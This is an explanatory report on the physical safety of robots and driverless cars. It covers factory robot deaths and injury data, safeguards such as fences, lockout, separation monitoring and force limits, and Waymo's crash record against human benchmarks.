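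Colleagues restarted the machines in both cases, but a sensor can also restart one. OSHA's technical manual on robots describes a service worker who cleaned a light sensor while the robot was still in automatic mode. The clean sensor signaled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck him. Something similar may have happened at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama in June 2016. The assembly line had stopped, and a 20-year-old worker went into a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. OSHA found that the company had no procedures to keep machinery from starting up during maintenance, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016).

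A robot that has lost power looks the same as one that has paused until the next signal, so experienced workers can misjudge the danger as easily as new ones.

### Why a slow robot can kill

If a robot hits someone who is free to move, the person's body recoils and the contact lasts only a fraction of a second, so the harm depends mostly on the robot's speed and weight. For example, a blow from an arm whose moving parts behave like a 100-kilogram mass travelling at 25 centimetres a second would hurt but rarely kill. The moving parts carry about three joules of energy, as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 30 centimetres.

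If a robot arm pins a person against a machine, post or wall, the body can't recoil and the motors keep pushing. The force can then rise to the robot's maximum and stay there. An arm that can push with 2,000 newtons can press on the chest about as hard as a 200-kilogram weight, even if it was moving slowly on contact.

In July 1984, a die-casting operator in Michigan entered the working area of a hydraulic robot, probably to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air gun. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The robot stalled when it hit him but kept pressing against his chest. A colleague heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The other workers could not free him with the robot's hand-held controller, but a manager did so with one from another robot. The man died five days later of brain damage. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* by the US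 National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) says that X-rays showed no broken bones and that he had no visible crushing injury. The pressure probably stopped his breathing, but his family refused an autopsy that could have confirmed this.

CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) explains that the plant had installed the pole as a safety measure to restrict unwanted movement of the robot's arm. NIOSH later warned that free-standing posts can create gaps just large enough to trap a person.

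Engineers call a condition that a machine can enter after a fault without causing harm a "safe state". For a fixed robot arm, this usually means standing still without power. That protects anyone who is not yet touching the robot, but it may not help someone the robot has already pinned. Many arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off, so rescuers need a way to move the arm.

### What the injury records show

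Deaths caused by robots are rare. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each account to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them (78%), a robot moving under its own power struck the person. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The census records the task for 17 of these maintenance deaths, and 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

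Maintenance appears in 42% of the accounts up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. Part of that rise may reflect better records, since the accounts became much longer from 2011.

Deaths barely changed, from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the next 13. Over roughly the same period, yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot therefore probably fell, but this is only an inference, because the installation figures cover the whole world and the death figures cover one country.

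*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that OSHA received between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. Mobile robots account for a larger share of these accidents than of the deaths Layne counted, perhaps because a vehicle that runs over a foot is less likely to kill than an arm that crushes a head. Mobile robots had also become more common by 2015.

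The largest and newest count comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 claims, only one of them for a death. In 85% of the claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries. Overexertion, such as lifting parts into a robot's station, caused another 21%, and falls, slips and trips caused 11%. In almost a fifth of the claims, the robot had no power at the time. Six people who could never work again accounted for 49% of all the money paid or set aside.

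| Study | What it counted | Number | Involving stationary robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 83% |
| Sanders and colleagues | Accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | 77 | 70% |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 87% |

Temporary workers appear often in the Ohio data. Employees of staffing agencies made 114 of the claims, and 98 of those people were working in manufacturing. Temporary workers tend to know the site less well and have less safety training than permanent employees.

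Yearly claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for more than a week fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but their only evidence is the timing. They could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The state scheme also leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and are the most likely to have many robots.

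There is less evidence from the past few years. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" contain 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine were fatal, including one death from natural causes. The list is incomplete, and a few entries seem to involve other machines, such as one that winds fabric or paper.

None of these sources records how many hours people spent near robots. Ten injuries in a year would be alarming if 50 people worked beside robots, but unremarkable if 50,000 did. Without those hours, nobody can calculate whether working beside a robot is more dangerous per hour than working beside a conventional press or a forklift. The missing data also makes it difficult to compare robots fairly with driverless cars, because analysts measure road crashes per mile driven.

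### Strain from the pace, and the danger robots remove

Deaths and amputations are also a poor measure of harm that builds up slowly. When machines bring goods to a worker, software can set the pace, and Liu expects this to be one of the first signs of physical automation. Repeating the same movements faster can injure wrists, shoulders and backs even if the robot never touches anyone.

The best evidence on how robots affect worker safety comes from Amazon's warehouses, which Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood studied in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2023). Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones and other injuries that keep people off work. They also had 77% more sprains, strains and other injuries that usually lead to lighter duties, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). At those rates, robots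 would reduce total injuries only if a warehouse without them had nearly twice as many severe injuries as minor ones.

Thousands of online posts by Amazon workers help explain the pattern. People at sites with robots found the work less exhausting because machines did the heavy lifting and long walks. But some said they had to pick items two to three times as fast as people at other sites, and that the job was more repetitive.

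Other figures conflict. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a union coalition's report of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its other sites. Amazon reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time injuries than its other sites. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. If the unions count an injury as serious when it puts someone on light duty, their figure includes strains that Ravindran and colleagues would class as minor. Robotic sites may also differ from the others in size, age and workload, and both the unions and Amazon have an interest in what the figures show.

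Robots take over some dangerous work. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study in which exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. They also cite research on developing countries, where injury rates rose in the first years after factories adopted robots and fell later as safety rules took effect. Robots can make a plant safer overall, but the benefit may take years and depends on how the employer organises the remaining work.

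### Fences and interlocks

The oldest safeguard is a fence that keeps people out of the robot's reach. Workers have to get in sometimes, so the gate has an interlock, a switch that makes the robot stop when the gate opens. Some entrances have a light curtain instead of a gate, a row of light beams that stops the robot when anything blocks a beam.

A light curtain has to be far enough away for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance S as:

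S = K × T + C

A light curtain must be at least K × T + C from the danger, where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time the whole system takes to stop, and C allows for how far a hand can get through the beams before they detect it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives K as 1,600 millimetres a second for someone walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand, and C as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30 and the system takes 0.4 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 768 millimetres from the danger for someone walking in (1,600 × 0.4 + 8 × 16).

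Fences can't reliably keep workers out if they have gaps. The Michigan plant had a 32-inch opening beside the interlocked gate and a 19-inch opening at the far end of the rail. The operator had finished a training course on the robot three weeks earlier, and his colleagues had warned him about going inside while it was running. NIOSH thought his behaviour may have been the main cause, but it also recommended replacing rails with proper fences, and the company closed the gaps.

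Interlocks detect an open gate but not a person behind a closed one. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes how a robot killed an 18-year-old on 2 December 2024 after he entered its enclosure to clean a sensor. The sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as they should, but a colleague who didn't know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel. Plants can reduce this risk by putting the reset button where the operator can see the whole cell, or by adding floor mats or scanners that block a restart while anyone is inside.

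### Lockout during maintenance

Lockout protects people who have to go inside. Before entering, each worker shuts off the machine's energy supply, puts a personal padlock on the switch and keeps the key. They then release any stored energy, for example by lowering a raised arm or emptying a pressurised cylinder, and try to start the machine to check that it stays off. A colleague at the control panel can't restart the robot by mistake, because the power stays off until everyone inside has come out and removed their lock. Proper lockout would very likely have prevented the deaths in Alabama in 2016 and in the 2024 case.

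People skip lockout mainly because it takes time. OSHA names pressure to resume production as a source of accidents, and less reliable robots increase that pressure. The production line in the earlier example, where 98% of the robot's attempts succeed, needs about nine interventions in an eight-hour shift. If each one required five minutes of lockout, the line would lose about three-quarters of an hour, even though clearing a jam might take only 20 seconds. A more reliable robot is safer even if its safeguards are no better, because people have fewer reasons to go near it.

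Lockout also can't cover jobs that need the power on, such as teaching the robot a new movement. For these, OSHA's manual calls for a manual mode that limits the robot to 250 millimetres a second. The worker carries a control with a three-position switch and has to hold the switch in its middle position for the robot to move. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

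The switch mainly protects whoever is holding it. A second person in the cell depends on the first to notice them in time, and other machines nearby may not be connected to the switch. The speed limit gives people time to step away, but it doesn't help someone with a wall behind them. The worker who died in 2018 was checking a repair while an operator ran the robots through their normal cycle. That kind of check should be done from outside the cell.

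### Speed and separation monitoring

Some jobs require people and robots to share a space, so a fence can't separate them. Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors, often laser scanners, to track how close people are. The robot works at full speed when nobody is near, slows down as someone approaches, and stops before they can reach it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a formula for the necessary distance in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It has since merged the specification into its main standard for installing industrial robots, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). The formula is:

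S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person moves before the robot stops. Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and Ss is how far it moves while braking. C is again the distance a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards them at one metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, the robot travels 0.15 metres while braking, and the allowances come to 0.2 metres. The system then has to start reacting by the time the person is about 1.1 metres away. The last two columns of the table change one thing at a time.

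| Part of the distance | Example | Robot twice as fast | Reaction takes 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement (Sh) | 0.64 m | 1.12 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot before braking (Sr) | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 m |
| Robot while braking (Ss) | 0.15 m | 0.60 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances (C + Zd + Zr) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 2.12 m | 2.13 m |

Doubling the robot's speed nearly doubles the distance, because with the same brakes it takes twice as long to stop and travels four times as far while doing so. A slow sensor has just as large an effect. The person's movement makes up more than half of the distance in every column, so even a robot that could stop instantly would need some space around it. The times in the example are, if anything, too short. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop for its robot, so the person's movement alone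 accounts for 0.85 metres.

The formula can give too short a distance when its assumptions are wrong. It assumes a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk. Someone running at three metres a second would cover 1.2 metres in the example before the robot stopped, instead of 0.64, and could hit the robot while it was still moving.

Sensors can also miss people or misjudge where they are. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, tested four ways of locating people with a depth camera and AI, and checked the results with motion-capture markers. At six metres, the distance error for some body parts was more than half a metre, well over the whole allowance in the example. The methods that track individual body parts had trouble with the outstretched arms of seated people. One method that looks for the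 whole body didn't detect the person at all in certain poses.

Employers still have a reason to want such cameras. In a test where a robot and a worker shared an engine block, the robot finished its screws more than 15% faster with the best camera method than with a standard laser scanner. A laser scanner can't distinguish a person from a trolley, so its safety margins have to be larger. Bricher and Müller tested only one person on one task, and they stress that their system is not certified for use in a plant.

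### Power and force limiting

The fourth safeguard allows contact but limits its force to prevent injury. Some robots are too light and weak to do much harm. Others measure the force in each joint and stop when it exceeds a limit. OSHA notes that these robots usually run well below their maximum speed and load, which reduces output. Many plants let the robot run fast when nobody is near and slow it to a speed at which contact is safe when someone approaches.

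ISO gives pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body and distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot bumps into someone who can recoil. In quasi-static contact, it clamps a body part against something, as in the Michigan death. The installer has to work out which parts of the body the robot could touch and in which kind of contact, then measure the force and pressure. The installer also has to prevent contact with the face, temples and throat.

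Pressure matters as well as force, because a small contact area concentrates the load. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that the permitted force is the maximum pressure multiplied by the contact area. If the limit for some part of the body were 200 newtons per square centimetre, a rounded pad touching one square centimetre could press with 200 newtons, but a metal edge touching a tenth of that area could press with only 20. Joint sensors can't distinguish the pad from the edge, so a robot that was safe with one gripper can become dangerous when someone fits another or gives it sheet metal to carry. OSHA warns that even robots that can lift only three kilograms can be part of very dangerous installations. The fixtures around the robot also matter, because a push that would only bruise someone against a flat table could be fatal against a probe like the one in the 2018 accident.

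The force also depends on where the contact occurs. Bricher and Müller set their robot to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton-metres. That corresponds to 20 newtons at one metre from the joint, but 200 newtons at ten centimetres, where a finger could get caught between two sections of the arm.

The thresholds are uncertain. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, describes most of the ISO limits as preliminary and cites pain measurements from only 112 people. It also cites impact tests on the shoulder in which the threshold was about 272 newtons for a cylinder and 168 for a wedge. The survey found no standard that covers pinching and crushing by multi-fingered hands, which humanoid makers are now fitting to their robots.

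## How the risk of driverless cars differs

Driverless cars have a longer public safety record than any other kind of embodied AI, but that record is weak evidence about factory robots. A factory keeps people safe largely by controlling who comes near its machines and what they do there. A company that runs driverless cars can't do that on a public street, so the car itself has to avoid almost every collision.

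### Strangers and trained workers

An employer can train the people who work near a robot and keep them out of its reach. Those safeguards sometimes fail, and workers can't always refuse a dangerous job. But the workers are adults who know the robot is there, and someone has a duty to tell them how it moves.

A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless car, but nearby cyclists and pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk, and a child crossing the road may not know what a driverless car is. Human drivers already endanger these people, so it makes sense to ask whether driverless cars endanger them less. A worker can ask for more than a lower risk, because an employer could often remove the danger altogether by moving the job or the safety fence.

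Operators control some of the conditions their cars drive in. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, chooses the cities where its cars drive, and none of the cities in its safety data gets much snow. But it can't control roadworks, parked vehicles or other people's driving. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that highly automated cars were rarely the striking vehicle or the main contributor in their crashes. Much of the remaining danger therefore comes from people the operator can't control.

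### Speed and energy

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

| Moving object | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 kg car | 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 180,000 J |
| 2,000 kg car | 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 58,000 J |
| 2,000 kg car | 6 mph (2.7 m/s) | 7,200 J |
| Robot arm with 20 kg of moving mass | 1 m/s | 10 J |

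At 30 mph, the car carries about 18,000 times as much energy as the arm. The car keeps most of that energy when it hits someone, but a 60-kilogram pedestrian knocked up to nearly the car's speed still receives around 5,000 joules, 500 times the arm's total energy.

A car's speed also rules out one of the better factory safeguards, stopping the machine before anyone can reach it. A robot arm may need only 15 centimetres to brake. A car braking hard from 30 mph, slowing by seven metres per second each second, needs about 13 metres, plus 1.3 metres for each tenth of a second it takes to react. Pedestrians often walk within two metres of traffic. A car that stopped whenever someone came within its braking distance could hardly cross a city, so it has to predict what people will do, and some of its predictions will be wrong.

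Energy doesn't fully measure danger, though, because it leaves out crushing, which killed the Michigan operator. A car does most of its harm on impact, while a fixed arm can do its worst harm afterwards, by crushing someone.

### When stopping is not safe

A stationary robot arm with a fault can usually cut its power and stop. If a car stopped in the middle of a lane, another vehicle might hit it, or it might block an ambulance. A car with a fault often has to keep sensing, steering and braking until it can pull over safely, so it needs backups for all of those systems.

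According to Waymo's figures, rear-end crashes make up nearly half of its driverless cars' injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers in the same places. The share is high because Waymo's cars avoid most other kinds of crash, not because people run into them unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, and Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Better braking in driverless cars won't do much to stop inattentive drivers from hitting them from behind.

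### Situations nobody planned for

A welding robot works on the same few parts thousands of times, so its engineers can list most of what might go wrong. If something else happens, the robot can stop and wait for help. City traffic keeps producing situations that no one anticipated. Waymo has recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones, according to a headline in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

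Engineers once hoped to avoid the problem by making roads more like factories. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, described the attempt in *Sergey Levine*, an interview with the podcaster Ryan Peterman. The idea in the 1990s was to put magnetic sensors along highways and transmitters in cars, so that the cars wouldn't need sophisticated AI. Levine said it failed because, even if the sensors were enough 99% of the time, a person or a piece of rubbish in the road would disrupt the system. He credits Waymo's success to tackling messy streets directly, and he expects robots to need the same approach anywhere less orderly than a factory.

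Streets are more regular than many other places because they have lanes, signals and rules that most people usually follow. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* points out that homes, outdoor spaces and construction sites vary far more than highways do.

### Mistakes a machine can recover from

Levine expects robots to spread faster than driverless cars did, even though he considers manipulation a much harder problem in some ways. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that a robot can start with a narrow job and learn from its mistakes. Most parents would let a child try to wash the dishes unsupervised, but nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone. A robot that misfolds a shirt can fold it again and keep a record of how it recovered. A car that hits someone can't undo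 the harm, so its developer has to prevent nearly all serious mistakes before the car drives alone.

Levine has two further reasons for optimism. Today's models have some common sense, so they can guess what will happen on a slippery floor without falling on one. Developers can also choose jobs, places and machines where mistakes do little damage. He accepts that some handling jobs are safety-critical, and told Peterman that safety is probably one of the harder parts of robotics. He also has a commercial interest in robots spreading quickly.

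Levine's argument is strongest when the robot can fix its own mistake. In a factory, even a dropped part can be dangerous if someone has to enter the robot's cell to pick it up. Light, slow robots that can retry on their own or with remote help fit his description much better than a heavy arm.

A collision can't be undone, but a company can change how all its driverless cars behave with one software update, though the update may not work. The public schools in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's cars breaking the law near school buses 19 times. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software and said all affected cars had the fix by mid-November 2025. Most of the incidents known to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, happened after that. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether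 the fix was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### An easier task with a higher bar

The difficulty of a job is separate from how safely a company can let a machine attempt it. Driving is probably easier than handling objects with a robot hand. A car has to control little more than its steering, acceleration and braking, and its main aim is to avoid contact. A robot hand has to apply the right force to whatever it touches, and may have dozens of joints to coordinate. The results so far support this. Waymo's cars take passengers across cities with no driver, while the robots in Figure's test finished 56% of their chores in unfamiliar homes.

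A packing robot that needs help a few percent of the time can already earn money, but a car has to be far more reliable before anyone can use it. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A car that made one dangerous mistake every hundred miles would be better at driving than any current robot is at housework, but still much too dangerous for the road.

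Companies can therefore sell robots that handle objects long before those robots are as dependable as driverless cars. This supports Levine's forecast of fast adoption. It also means people will often work beside machines that still fail many times a day.

### Waymo's record up to June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash counts and its rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. Its latest release covers 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

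| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. They imply that Waymo's cars were in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers covering the same distance would have been in about 58. Luck could have played a part in such a small count, but the 95% confidence interval extends only to about nine crashes, which would still be 85% fewer than human drivers would have had.

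Pedestrians and cyclists, who never chose to be near a driverless car, were also injured in fewer crashes than expected. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

### How fair the benchmark is

The benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage estimates for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for all injuries because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the benchmark for serious injuries, which if anything makes its cars look worse by comparison.

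Another rule could make driverless cars look safer than they are. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and classifies cases without a report as unknown, though some may have been serious. Many of them would have to be serious to change the conclusion, since even 15 serious crashes would be 74% below the benchmark.

Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so TechSpot notes that the comparison may not show how the cars measure up against an attentive, sober driver. Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. The average driver is the right comparison for a pedestrian, who has no control over who is at the wheel, but it overstates the robotaxi's relative safety for a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one instead of driving.

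Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used data from the state regulator to show that nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger. This can lower Waymo's injury count, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including people outside its car, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seats. Since airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

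The best outside check on Waymo's safety figures is a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% lower rate for injury crashes, almost exactly what Waymo reports from far more miles. The study isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage.

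The IIHS results also varied between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the cars had driven few miles there. TechSpot adds that Waymo's crashes were more likely than human drivers' to happen in the dark, which is odd because the cars' laser and radar sensors don't need daylight.

### The child in Santa Monica

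On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

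Waymo said the child stepped out from behind an SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The child had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that it was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

By Waymo's figures, braking removed at least 88% of the car's kinetic energy, which may be why the injuries were minor. The car's speed before it braked is easier to criticize. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably breaking a 15 mph school-zone limit, but the NTSB's account mentions 25 mph, so it is unclear which limit applied.

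If the car had been doing 15 mph instead of 17 when the child appeared at the same distance, the same braking would probably have stopped it just before it hit the child. Braking distance depends on the change in the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes slightly more road than stopping completely from 15 mph (17² − 6² = 253, while 15² = 225).

A plant manager who found vehicles blocking the view at a crossing could have them towed and paint a line to keep the space clear, but Waymo could only have made its car drive past more slowly or take another street.

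### What crash rates leave out

A driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child doesn't raise the crash rate. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. They want companies to consider the safety of riders and people on the street as well as the quality of the driving. Records of near misses and traffic violations would also give earlier warning than injuries do. Factory managers can learn in the same way when a worker enters a robot cell without locking off the power and comes out unharmed.

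Crash rates can't be calculated for other makers, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. IIHS counted 89 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Waymo between 2021 and 2024, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for the remaining companies, including some with a human supervising. Without mileage, these counts don't show whether Cruise was safer or more dangerous than Waymo per mile. Waymo's results therefore can't be assumed to apply to any other company's cars.

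### How many miles amount to proof

If a fleet's true rate of serious crashes is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a fleet must drive about 3/r miles without a serious crash to rule out a rate of r with 95% confidence. For the benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, that is about 14 million miles.

In three cities, Waymo's cars have had no serious crashes, and Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each. The rule shows that these results aren't equally strong.

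| City | Benchmark, per million miles | Crash-free miles needed | Miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.15 | 20 million | 67 million |
| Austin | 0.17 | 18 million | 21 million |
| Atlanta | 0.22 | 14 million | 9 million |

Los Angeles passes easily, and Austin barely does. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

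Each crash raises the distance a fleet needs to drive, to about 4.7 divided by the rate after one crash and about 7.8 divided by the rate after three. Waymo's three serious crashes raise its requirement across all cities from 14 million miles to 37 million, a distance it passed long ago.

Fatal crashes are much rarer than less serious ones, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare its rate with that of human drivers. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it did better.

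The rule also assumes that the fleet's true crash rate stays the same. Waymo combines the miles from every version of its software, so a recent version could be worse even if the overall rate looks good. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so a new version can reach 14 million miles within weeks or a few months. Waymo could use those miles to check each major update, though it mostly publishes combined figures.

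### Why plants can't offer the same proof

For a plant, the equivalent of miles driven would be the hours people spend within reach of robots, but injury records don't include those hours. The 41 deaths Layne counted over 26 years therefore can't be turned into a rate, and neither can Cruise's 50 crashes.

Even with those hours, a single plant's record could prove very little. Suppose ordinary machinery seriously injured one person for every 10 million hours people worked beside it. To show that robots were safer, employers would need about 30 million hours without a serious injury. A plant where 50 people work beside robots full time accumulates about 100,000 hours a year, so reaching 30 million would take 300 years.

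Three hundred such plants could do it together in one year, but their robots would have to be similar enough to justify combining their records. Waymo's cars share most of their design and software. The danger from a robot arm depends on its tools and surroundings, so a new gripper or fixture can make a plant's earlier record irrelevant.

This doesn't mean that plants are more dangerous than robotaxis. An engineer can check that a fence keeps everyone away from a robot without waiting for injuries. The lack of statistics matters more when there is no fence and people's safety depends on how the robot behaves.

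### Warehouses, hospitals, pavements and homes

Many of the robots now entering use will work in places less controlled than a fenced cell but more controlled than a public road. Scientific American reports that engineers design many of them for one job in a clearly defined space, such as a warehouse, a hospital or a pavement.

| Setting | People nearby | Who controls the surroundings | What happens if the robot stops |
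|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory cell | Trained workers, mostly outside the fence | Employer | Usually safe |
| Warehouse | Workers, including temporary staff | Employer | Usually safe, but it can block an aisle |
| Hospital | Staff, patients and visitors | Hospital, except for who arrives | It can block a corridor in an emergency |
| Pavement | Strangers of any age | Mostly nobody | Usually safe, except while crossing a road |
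| Home | Residents, guests and children | Residents | A robot on two legs may fall |
| Road | Strangers of any age | Public authorities, in part | Often dangerous |

Warehouses are most like factories, because the employer still decides who comes in and where the aisles run. But mobile robots share the floor with people, so a fence can't protect everyone. Hospitals control their buildings almost as tightly, but they can't train their patients, some of whom are frail, confused or unable to move out of the way.

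Delivery robots on pavements also move among strangers, but with far less energy than cars. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres a second carries about 56 joules, roughly a three-thousandth of the car's energy at 30 mph. A collision could still knock over someone unsteady on their feet. The robot's low speed gives it more time to react and lets it stop almost anywhere, so the main dangers are tripping people, blocking a wheelchair and crossing the road.

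Robots in homes also move slowly, but homes have almost none of a plant's other protections. Nobody trains the residents or keeps the floor clear, and a toddler may grab the robot. Humanoids can also fall. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 90 centimetres, the fall releases about 530 joules, more than 50 times the energy of the moving arm. Cutting the power, which makes a fixed arm safe in most cases, could make a two-legged robot collapse on whoever is beside it. Rodney Brooks's essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* also discusses problems that engineers still have to solve before people can safely be near these robots as they walk.

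Levine told Peterman that companies face a choice between these settings. They can start sooner at structured sites with trained people, but a robot learns less from each hour there because the work varies so little. It would learn more in homes, but it has to be safer and more capable before it can start there. A company that begins with structured sites could reach its first homes with years of good safety data, nearly all of it collected around adults who knew how to stay out of the way.

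## What changes when a learned model controls the robot

A robot that repeats a program moves the same way every time, so an engineer can check its whole path before anyone goes near it. A learned model works out each movement from its instructions and the latest camera images, so nobody can list the robot's movements in advance. Fences still work, but safeguards that depend on knowing what the robot will do become weaker.

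### What plant safety takes for granted

A fence beyond the arm's full reach protects people whatever path the arm takes. A light curtain's required distance from the machine depends on how fast people approach and how long the machine takes to stop, not on the arm's path. Limits on contact force are less reliable with a learned model, because the arm may approach from an unexpected side or pick up something with an edge that nobody measured. Workers also rely on a programmed arm repeating its movements, which lets them learn where it swings and stand clear.

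A fixed program runs the same way in good or bad light, but a learned model may not, because glare or a failed lamp changes the images it uses to calculate movements. Rewording an instruction can also change its behaviour, though wording often has too little influence. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites simulated tests in which garbled instructions left a robot's movements almost unchanged.

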